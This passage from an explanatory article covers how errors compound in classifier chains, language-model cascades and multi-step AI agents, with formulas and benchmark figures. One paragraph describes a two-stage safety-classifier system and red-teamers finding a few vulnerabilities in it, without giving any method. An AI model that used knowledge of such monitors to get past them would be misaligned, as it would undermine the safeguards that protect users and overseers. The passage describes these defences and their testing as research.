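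The researchers used three standard data sets: emotions, with 593 examples and 6 labels; scene, with 2,407 examples and 6 labels; and the ten most common labels of yeast, with 2,417 examples. They trained chains in 500 random label orders and compared the error at each position with that of independent classifiers. On two data sets, the chain did worse from the start, and the gap grew along the chain. On the third, it did better in the first positions and worse later. Because the orders were random, harder labels were not systematically placed later in the chain.

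A second experiment used artificial data with 5 to 25 labels and only 50 training examples per run. When the labels were weakly related, the chain already performed worse than independent classifiers at five labels. When they were strongly related, it performed better for small and moderate numbers of labels, but not beyond 15. A strong relationship makes a correct earlier label useful, but it also makes a wrong one misleading. If the labels were unrelated, a classifier would mostly learn to ignore the earlier ones. Senge and colleagues also recommend putting easy labels first, because every later classifier receives the predictions for those labels.

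### Repairing the chain

The most direct remedy is to train each classifier on predicted labels, so that training resembles use. Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*, tested this on 11 data sets. It significantly lowered the share of wrong labels on eight and raised it on two. But the share of examples with at least one wrong label rose significantly on six and fell on only one. The full yeast data, with 14 labels, show both effects:

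| Measure | Trained on true labels | Trained on predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that were wrong | 22.4% | 20.7% |
| Examples with at least one wrong label | 81.0% | 84.7% |
| Wrong labels per example with any | 3.9 | 3.4 |

The ordinary chain made more errors than the one trained on predictions, but they were concentrated in fewer examples. Errors spreading from one classifier to the next would produce this pattern, though the ordinary chain may also have got more examples entirely right because it learned from accurate labels which ones belong together. Training on predictions is better when the goal is to minimize the number of wrong labels, but the ordinary chain may be better when every label in a set must be correct.

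Another remedy replaces the finished set of labels with the most similar set in the training data. This increased the share of completely correct label sets on all 11 data sets, for both types of chain. However, the system can never output a valid combination that is missing from the training data.

Averaging over several label orders reduces the influence of any one early mistake. In *Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2011), a longer version of the original paper, many chains with random orders vote on each label. A label that comes first in one chain may come last in another, where a mistake on it affects no other label. *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification* (2024) cites two large comparisons in which these ensembles were among the best methods. Fifty chains take about fifty times as much computation to train and run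 as one, and voting does not help when an item's features mislead every chain. Choosing the order separately for each item can improve on a single fixed order, according to *Learning Context-Dependent Label Permutations for Multi-Label Classification*, but this also takes a lot of computation.

A chain can also keep several candidate label sets, as a hierarchy can keep several branches, and choose the set with the highest overall probability. With 14 labels, a computer can check all 16,384 possible sets. One data set in the 2019 study has 159 labels, far too many for a complete search, so a system would have to drop most candidates along the way and might drop the right one.

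### Deferral and shared errors in language-model cascades

A system can also pass uncertain cases to a better judge. In a typical language-model cascade, a small, cheap model answers first, and the system keeps its answer if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, a larger model answers. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) analyses the error of such a cascade in terms of covariances, which measure how often deferral coincides with each model's mistakes. If the system defers a share p of questions, and the two models have overall error rates e_small and e_big, the cascade's error rate is

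(1 − p) e_small + p e_big + Cov(deferred, big model wrong) − Cov(deferred, small model wrong)

Suppose the small model is wrong on 20% of questions and the large one on 10%, and the system defers 30% of questions to the large model. Deferring at random would give an error rate of 17%. A good threshold might defer three quarters of the questions the small model gets wrong, so that its remaining errors affect only 5 of every 100 questions overall. But the deferred questions are harder than average. If the large model gets a quarter of them wrong, that adds 7.5 errors per 100 questions, for a total error rate of 12.5%. The cascade is cheaper than using the large model for everything, but less accurate. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* suggests that it may be better to avoid cascades where errors are expensive, as in medical diagnosis.

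Deferral improves an answer only when the small model is wrong and the large one is right. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) therefore trains a separate model to predict which questions meet both conditions. Such questions are less common when the two models find the same questions hard. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, found that different language models' confidence levels tended to rise and fall together, especially within a model family. The rank correlations they highlight range from 0.20 to 0.58, where 0 means no relationship.

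In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested directly whether language models repeat a first-stage model's errors when judging texts against written criteria, with human ratings as the reference. The first stage was one of two "decision models", Jev or Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. For each decision model, they took its 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven collections of ratings, and compared them with three language models' verdicts on the same cases. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

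Some of these errors may be reasonable judgements. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts rated by several people, the raters disagreed on 62. They were unanimous on the other ten, so disagreement cannot explain those. The overlap limited what a cascade could gain. With inexpensive language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold using the test answers. The cascades were more useful for saving money. On most of the nine collections, they matched the best language-model judge at less than half its cost.

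Companies also use layered classifiers to block harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a small classifier screens every conversation and passes about 10% to a larger one. The system blocks a conversation only if both classifiers flag it, so any attack the small one misses gets through. The researchers therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. False alarms at that stage use extra computing time but do not by themselves block the user.

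People trying to break the safeguards found 5 serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the two-stage system, and 2 in 226,000 queries to an earlier single classifier. Both rates are about 0.009 per thousand queries, so there is no sign that the first stage let many more attacks through, but the counts are too small to rule out a considerable difference. In a later version, the first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. The second stage combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. This version flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers pick up partly different signals, and that combining them can work better than using either alone.

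## How step errors add up over a whole task

A screening cascade that keeps 99% of faces at each of ten stages loses nearly 10% of them overall. The same multiplication applies to an agent that must get every step right, but it may take hundreds of steps.

### The standard formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting t steps right is

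task success = pᵗ

To find the length of task the agent completes with probability s, set pᵗ equal to s and take logarithms:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 80% | With 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete at the same success rate. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though the improvement would barely show on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress in AI look slower than it is.

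The formula assumes that errors are independent, that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration, and accuracy did not stay constant in their own experiment. They note that the computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in 2023, when he argued that a language model becomes more likely to go wrong as its answer gets longer.

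The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models, was almost perfect on the first turn when it answered without reasoning beforehand, but within 15 turns, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. With a constant accuracy of 96% on every turn, more than half would still have been error-free. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, even though the researchers judged each turn from the total the model had reached, whether or not that total was correct. Accuracy fell partly because earlier errors made later ones more likely, as the next section explains.

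Changing accuracy is easy to include in the formula. The hazard hₜ is the chance that the first mistake comes at step t, if none has come before. When any mistake ruins the task,

task success = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

An agent's hazard at a step is its chance of failing there after completing all the earlier steps. Its chance of completing the whole task is the product of one minus the hazard at each step, whether or not the steps are independent. An agent with a constant hazard of 1% completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If its hazard rises evenly from 1% to 3% over the task, it completes about 13%.

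### Errors that cluster

Errors are correlated when they occur in the same runs more often than chance would predict. It is tempting to think that this makes long tasks harder to complete, but at a fixed step accuracy it makes them easier. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + Cov(step 1 wrong, step 2 wrong)

The covariance is positive when the two failures tend to coincide. Suppose each step fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both steps succeed in 81% of runs. If the steps always fail together, both succeed in 90%, because all the failures occur in the same 10% of runs.

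The effect grows with length. Imagine an agent that is always right in half of its runs, perhaps because it has understood the instructions, and has a step accuracy of 0.90 in the other half. Its average step accuracy is 0.95. Over 20 steps, its task success is

½ × 1.00²⁰ + ½ × 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.56

or 56%. If every run had a step accuracy of 0.95, the figure would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Both agents make one error per run on average, but the first agent's errors are all in half of its runs. On the yeast data, the errors of the classifier chain trained on true labels clustered in a similar way.

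Average step accuracy over whole runs can be a misleading guide to task success. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 2%, meaning a 2% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and then gets half of the remaining steps wrong. It completes 67% of 20-step tasks. Its average step accuracy is only about 90%, because the failed runs contain so many wrong steps, and raising that average to the 20th power predicts a success rate of 12%. Predictions of task success should therefore use the hazard, measured only on the steps up to the first mistake.

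Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion about correlation in an appendix. They suppose that each of T steps fails with probability ε, and that the covariance between any two failures is ρε², where ρ is positive. They correctly show that correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps. From this they conclude that

P(all steps right) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

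so that task success falls faster than it would with independent errors. The two steps that always fail together are a counterexample. Here T is 2, ε is 0.1 and the covariance is 0.09, so the right-hand side is exp(−0.29), or about 0.75, but both steps succeed in 90% of runs. The mistake is in the move from variance to success. A higher variance with the same average means more runs with many failures and also more runs with none.

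The measurements by Khanal and colleagues do not depend on this derivation. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, three times each in two harnesses. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. In the simpler harness, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours. Success on longer tasks averaged 52.1%.

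The paper uses two models as examples of success falling faster than independent errors would predict, but most of the ten models tested do not fit that pattern. The calculation treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long ones, but it completed only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo, the other example, completed 12.1% of medium tasks, against a prediction of 28.6%. Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts, including Mistral 24B, which completed 62.6% against a prediction of 30%. The multipliers are also rough. By human time, a long task is at least six times as long as a short one, and a factor of six would lower the prediction for Qwen3 30B to 19%, below what it achieved.

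The decline is clear, but it could have several causes. Longer tasks may be harder at every step, or the risk of failure at each step may rise during a run. Khanal and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 Air failed to finish even the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign of correlated errors, but it fits at least as well with longer tasks being harder from the start. Their harness also ended any run that used more than 120,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word), and long tasks are more likely to reach such a limit.

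The effect of task length also depended on the type of work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partial completion, programming fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, but programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The time a task takes a person can therefore be a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to make a mistake.

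### Half-lives

Human time is nevertheless the most common measure of task length for agents. The research organisation METR plots an agent's success rate against the time people need for each task and reads off the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow from a constant hazard for every minute of human time. If T₅₀ is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time,

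task success = (½)^(t / T₅₀)

This is the standard formula with minutes in place of steps, which makes T₅₀ a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If the hazard is constant, the task length an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, which predicts 19 minutes at 80%, and METR measured 15. Ord considered this close enough given how noisy the data were. Across models, however, METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% lengths four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths,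 while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

task success = exp(−(t / λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and all were significantly below 1. For people, k was about 0.37.

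The choice of curve matters most when an agent must be highly reliable. If an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time, a constant hazard implies that it completes 52-second tasks 99% of the time. A Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies that it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 3 seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that the task length it predicts for 99% success is 20 times as long as the Weibull's. The data are not yet enough to tell which curve is right.

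A value of k below 1 can arise even if agents don't become safer as they work through a task, because METR's curve compares different tasks, some of which are harder per minute of human time. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 4 hours. The average success rate is 55% on one-hour tasks, 38% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same for all tasks, doubling the task length would square the success rate, so 55% would fall to 30% and 38% would fall to 15%. The actual averages fall more slowly, so the hazard seems to decrease even though it is constant within every task. The easy tasks keep the average up, just as the error-free runs did in the example of clustered errors. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

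Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that under a standard model of how tasks differ, the estimate of k from METR's curve is a lower limit on k within a task. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied difficulty between tasks. The fitted k was 0.53, even lower than the typical estimate for real agents.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information about whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, the chance of completing a one-hour task twice equals the chance of completing a similar two-hour task once. If the hazard rises during a task, completing the two-hour task is less likely, because its second hour is riskier than its first. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model.

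For the five leading models in METR's older set of runs, the comparison gave evidence against a constant or falling hazard. The evidence from the newer set was less clear. Three of five leading models showed the same pattern when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, but none of ten did when Zhao used only the tasks for which METR had timed people.

These results assume that repeated runs are independent, that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and that a short task is like the beginning of a longer one. If difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete the tasks, the data would look the same as if the hazard rose within each task. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to tell these two explanations apart.

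### Subtasks alone and in chains

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, compared how agents performed on subtasks alone and in chains. The researchers work at Postman, which makes tools for APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. In one subtask, a nightly download has failed because a login token expired, and the error message points to the way to renew it. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the latest reading and report its value and reference number. A run passes only if the simulated system ends in the correct state and every field of the agent's final answer is correct.

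The benchmark has 13 simulated environments, or "worlds", with 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of up to 20 subtasks. Nineteen models attempted each subtask and chain five times, for 44,362 runs in total. The average success rate was 92.9% on single subtasks. On chains of 20 subtasks, which 11 of the worlds had, it was 60.9%, or 74.4% without two worlds where no model completed the full chain. A reference solution passed both of those chains, so they are solvable, but their instructions leave out intermediate steps that the grader checks.

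Wan and colleagues predicted how often each model would complete a chain of subtasks if errors were independent, by multiplying its success rates on the individual subtasks of each world. For chains of two, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%. For chains of 20 in the nine remaining worlds, the predicted rate was 41.4%, well below the observed 74.4%. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single subtasks, which predicts about 35% for 20 in a row. Its observed rate was 72.7%, even with the two unsolved worlds included.

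Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is selective grading, where a chain passes if the last subtask and any earlier results it depends on are right, so a run can skip or fail other subtasks and still pass. The median successful run on a 20-subtask chain took 14 tool calls. The second is correlated competence, meaning that a model that handles a world's early subtasks tends to handle the later ones too.

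The benchmark cannot separate the two explanations, and selective grading could account for the whole gap. A prediction of 41.4% for 20 subtasks implies a success rate of about 95.7% on each. At that rate, a chain of about seven subtasks with independent errors would succeed 74.4% of the time. If the typical chain depended on only seven subtasks, correlation would not be needed to explain the gap. APIFlow-Bench therefore shows that multiplying subtask success rates can badly underestimate success on a chain, but not how strongly errors within a run are correlated.

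Unexpectedly, most failed runs left the system in the correct state and got only the final answer wrong, for example by giving a wrong value or omitting a field. Across the nine worlds, 219 of 855 runs failed, and 169 of those (77%) failed this way. Two worlds accounted for 167 of the 169. Models passed the 20-subtask chain 4.2% of the time in one of them and 17.9% in the other.

These figures imply that the other seven worlds had 50 failures in 665 runs, a success rate of about 92%, which is almost the same as for single subtasks. Most of the drop from 92.9% to 74.4% came from two chains with a difficult last step, and very little came from a risk that built up with every subtask. Wan and colleagues say that a longer chain gives an agent more chances to meet the one part it cannot handle. With only nine worlds, another set of chains could easily give a different overall rate.

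### Succeeding every time

A single success rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Two measures of repeated runs help to separate these cases. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has probability p of completing a particular task and its runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

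pass^k = pᵏ

At p = 0.8, five runs give a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 33%.

In APIFlow-Bench, the models' pass@5 ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, a spread of 7 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap open-weight model, had the highest. Pass^5 ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, a spread of 44 points, while Wan and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a spread of about 7. Given five attempts, even the weakest model could do nearly all the tasks that the strongest could, so the models differed mainly in how consistently they succeeded. An agent that sends payments or deletes records may not be able to try again after a failure, so pass^5 is often the more useful figure for such work.

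Raising a success rate averaged over many tasks to the kth power does not give the correct pass^k. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 68.5% of its runs, and 0.685⁵ is 15%, but its pass^5 was 42.2%. Its successes were concentrated in certain tasks because some were easy for it and others nearly impossible. Khanal and colleagues cite a similar result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single run and 25% in all eight runs, while 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

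METR's data have the same feature. In one analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. In another, the task length that agents could complete in four runs out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length they could complete in a single run. With a constant hazard and independent runs, it would have been four times shorter.

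### Voting on every step

The standard formula fails most clearly when a system can correct its mistakes. If the system corrects a share r of its errors before they affect anything else, the effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). At a step accuracy of 0.99, correcting nine errors in ten raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as making the agent ten times less likely to err.

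Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A system that made the right move 99.9% of the time and never repaired a mistake would have essentially no chance of finishing without an error.

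The system called a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, separately for each move. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers to the same step until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next call. Answers counted as the same only if they matched exactly.

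If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. With a step accuracy of 99.9% and independent votes, a lead of two gives a 35% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes. In the actual run, the system completed every move without an error.

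Voting works only if repeated samples seldom make the same mistake. In two runs of GPT-4.1-mini on 10,000 random steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that the model got wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's error rate rose to around 10% once an answer passed about 700 tokens. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. If a model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. GPT-6.1 repeated most of its wrong clicks in the pointing test described earlier, so voting among its calls would have corrected few of them.

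The puzzle suited this method. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model did not have to plan. Each step was small and had one correct answer, so votes were easy to compare. The researchers knew the correct answers in advance and could estimate the error rate from a sample of steps and choose the required vote lead before paying for the full run. The position of the disks contained everything the next call needed, so no call had to read a long history that might include earlier mistakes. The system also settled each vote before acting on it.

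Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out clear instructions a million times. Planning a trip would be much harder to divide this way. Several hotels might be acceptable, which would split the vote, and a model that overlooks a three-night minimum stay may overlook it in every sample.

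## Why one mistake makes the next more likely

An agent that has just made a mistake may be more likely to make another, for at least three reasons. A language model produces text that fits its context, so it may imitate mistakes in that context. An agent may store a false statement and rely on it in later decisions. And a wrong action can put the agent in a situation that its training did not cover.

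When the kitchen robot mistakes a tomato for an apple, that error can lead to more in three ways. Once its context contains several such errors, the robot may imitate them and produce more wrong labels. It may reuse a false belief, meaning a false statement that later steps treat as true, by recording that the apple is ready and moving on to the next line of the recipe. Or it may crush the tomato with a grip meant for apples and wet the worktop, which puts it in an unfamiliar situation if its training never included wet worktops.

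### Imitating errors in the context

In the running-sum task described earlier, a model looked up one number per turn and added it to a total, and its accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The growing length of the context might have caused the fall, regardless of what it contained, or the model's own earlier mistakes might have caused it, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

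To separate the effect of context length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the planted answers are correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn comes from the length of the context, because the model's own mistakes have been removed. Raising the share of wrong answers leaves the length unchanged, so any further drop comes from the errors.

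Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history was fully correct, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. An inherited wrong total does not explain the further drop, because it does not count as a new error. Since the researchers changed only the errors in the history, the experiment is direct evidence that past mistakes cause new ones, at least on this task.

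Larger models were better at handling long contexts but not at handling errors in them. With a correct history, accuracy at turn 100 rose with model size and was nearly perfect for Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The same models still became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that both results could arise because a model that is better at continuing a pattern follows its examples more closely, whether they are correct or wrong.

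The effect disappeared in Qwen3's "thinking" models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models learned to write out their reasoning before each answer through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it text to copy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have reduced the models' tendency to produce the most likely next text. They also suggest that the models may have handled each turn more independently because the set-up removed the reasoning from earlier turns.

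Models without this training still got worse with more planted errors, even when asked to reason step by step. Asking models to check their previous total helped the Gemma 3 family at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but only because the next sum requires nothing older than the latest total.

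*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for errors that act through the context. Let q be the chance of error at a step when all earlier steps are correct, and let c measure how much earlier errors add to it. If q is the same at every step, the chance of error at step t is roughly

qₜ ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q at 1% and c at 0.05, the chance of error is 2.5% at step 20 and 11% at step 50. By step 100 the formula gives an impossible 125%, so it can only describe the early part of such a run. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data. It also notes that a positive c does not guarantee a rising error rate if some steps are harder than others. An agent whose task gets easier towards the end could make fewer errors there, even while imitating its earlier errors.

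During training, a language model usually continues correct text, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy in 2015. In 2023, Zhang, Press and colleagues described how hallucinations, false statements that language models make up, can lead to more false statements. Classifier chains have the same mismatch when they train on true labels but run on predicted ones.

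It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters for agents doing realistic work. Sinha and colleagues searched human notes on failed runs for signs that the agent had repeated its mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation). There was no comparison group of runs with corrected histories. An agent may also repeat an action because it is working from a false assumption or can't find an alternative, so the estimates may include failures that self-conditioning didn't cause.

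### Reusing a false belief

The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" kept waiting for a reply because it falsely believed that it had asked Alex a question. That belief was enough to keep it going wrong, even if it wasn't imitating an earlier mistake. According to Wang and colleagues, two observations during the run contained evidence of the error, but the agent acted on neither.

A false belief can also spread from one agent to another. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent may pick up a false statement from a retrieved page, keep it in memory and pass it to another agent, which then acts on it. Ordinary software checks offer little protection because they can confirm that a stored item is intact, but not that it is true.

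Agents often have the evidence they would need to correct the belief. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, using an LLM to judge them. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs in which an agent noticed the contradiction and went on to succeed, so the 88% is a poor guide to how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

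These runs are consistent with the finding that a history full of errors did not affect Qwen3's thinking models, because the running-sum score counts only new mistakes. A model could carry a false total through all 100 turns and still score 100% if it added every number correctly. The test therefore shows that thinking models can avoid making new errors after old ones, but not that they find and correct a false value they have inherited.

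An agent also depends on its history more than the running-sum models did. Those models needed to look up one number and add it, and the wrong answers in their context gave them no reason to do either badly. The agent waiting for Alex had to decide what to do next from an incorrect record of what it had already done. Even with better reasoning, an agent that starts from "I have asked Alex" would still conclude that it should wait. To discover the mistake, it would have had to reopen the chat and check who had received the message.

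### Reaching unfamiliar situations

The third explanation comes from research on imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the situations the expert meets and the action taken in each, then trains a classifier to predict the action. If the expert is a driver who keeps to the middle of the road, the records will contain few examples of a car near the edge. One small steering mistake by the classifier can take the car to the edge, where the classifier is more likely to steer wrongly again.

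Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage this can do. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose a task has H steps, the copy has a chance ε of choosing the wrong action at each step, and every step off the expert's path costs one point. In the worst case, the copy never gets back on the path. It makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and then loses a point for that step and for every later one, or H − t + 1 points. The expected loss is

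Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ × (H − t + 1) ≤ min(H, εH²)

With an error rate of 0.1%, the copy loses an average of 4.9 points on a 100-step task and 18.8 on a 200-step task. Doubling the length almost quadruples the loss, because the copy has twice as many chances to leave the path and loses more steps, on average, when it does. A copy that returned to the path immediately after each mistake would lose an average of only 0.1 points on the 100-step task and 0.2 on the 200-step task.

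For behaviour cloning, the error rate alone cannot support a better guarantee than this quadratic one. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that in the example Ross and Bagnell used to prove this, a learner could copy the expert perfectly after a single demonstration. Ross and Bagnell's result shows how much a given error rate can hurt performance, but not how much data a learner needs to reduce that rate.

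Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The method has the learner practise in the situations that its own mistakes produce. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes the procedure:

1. Let a mixture of the expert and the current copy control the system, and record the situations that follow.
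2. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these situations.
3. Add the answers to all the data collected so far.
4. Train a new copy on the whole collection, and repeat.

The copy now gets examples of what to do near the edge of the road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a 3D racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. DAgger did better than earlier methods on both.

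*How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives DAgger's guarantee, which replaces H² with μH, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can steer back to the middle of the road in a few steps, μ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But μ can be as large as H when one mistake sends the car over a cliff, and the loss can then grow quadratically again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* accordingly finds that DAgger cannot improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case.

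Behaviour cloning can also avoid quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss that language models also use in training. It shows that the performance loss can grow linearly with task length if the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and applies the same rule at every step. This is compatible with the 2010 result, which takes the error rate as given.

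Language models first learn from text that people wrote, much as a cloned driver learns from someone else's driving. Reinforcement learning is closer to DAgger in that the model practises in situations its own actions created. Many of an agent's mistakes also lead to familiar situations. A failed test or a missing file is common in the text and code that models learn from, while an account renamed after an absent colleague probably is not. The worst-case formula therefore shows what can happen when an agent cannot recover from a mistake, but it doesn't predict how fast errors will multiply in a particular agent.

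### How often one wrong step follows another

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how errors follow one another in real runs. They used 565 runs on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in open-source software, and 1,851 on TerminalBench, where agents use a computer through typed commands. Each step was labeled correct or incorrect.

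In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. The stickiness ratio is the second rate divided by the first, and Rahman and colleagues put it at 13.7 for software engineering and 10.9 for computer use.

A two-state model shows what such rates would mean over a whole run. Let a be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and b the chance after a wrong one, and assume that nothing before the previous step matters. Over a long run, bursts of errors must begin as often as they end, so

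share of wrong steps = a / (a + 1 − b)

average length of a burst = 1 / (1 − b)

For software engineering, the share of steps with errors is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596), or 4.8%, and the average burst lasts 1 / 0.596, or 1.7 steps. If an agent starts without an error, the probability that it completes 30 steps without one is 0.970³⁰, or about 40%. If errors were independent and occurred at the same 4.8% rate, the probability would be 0.952³⁰, or about 23%.

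| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Share of wrong steps in the long run | 4.8% | 11.2% |
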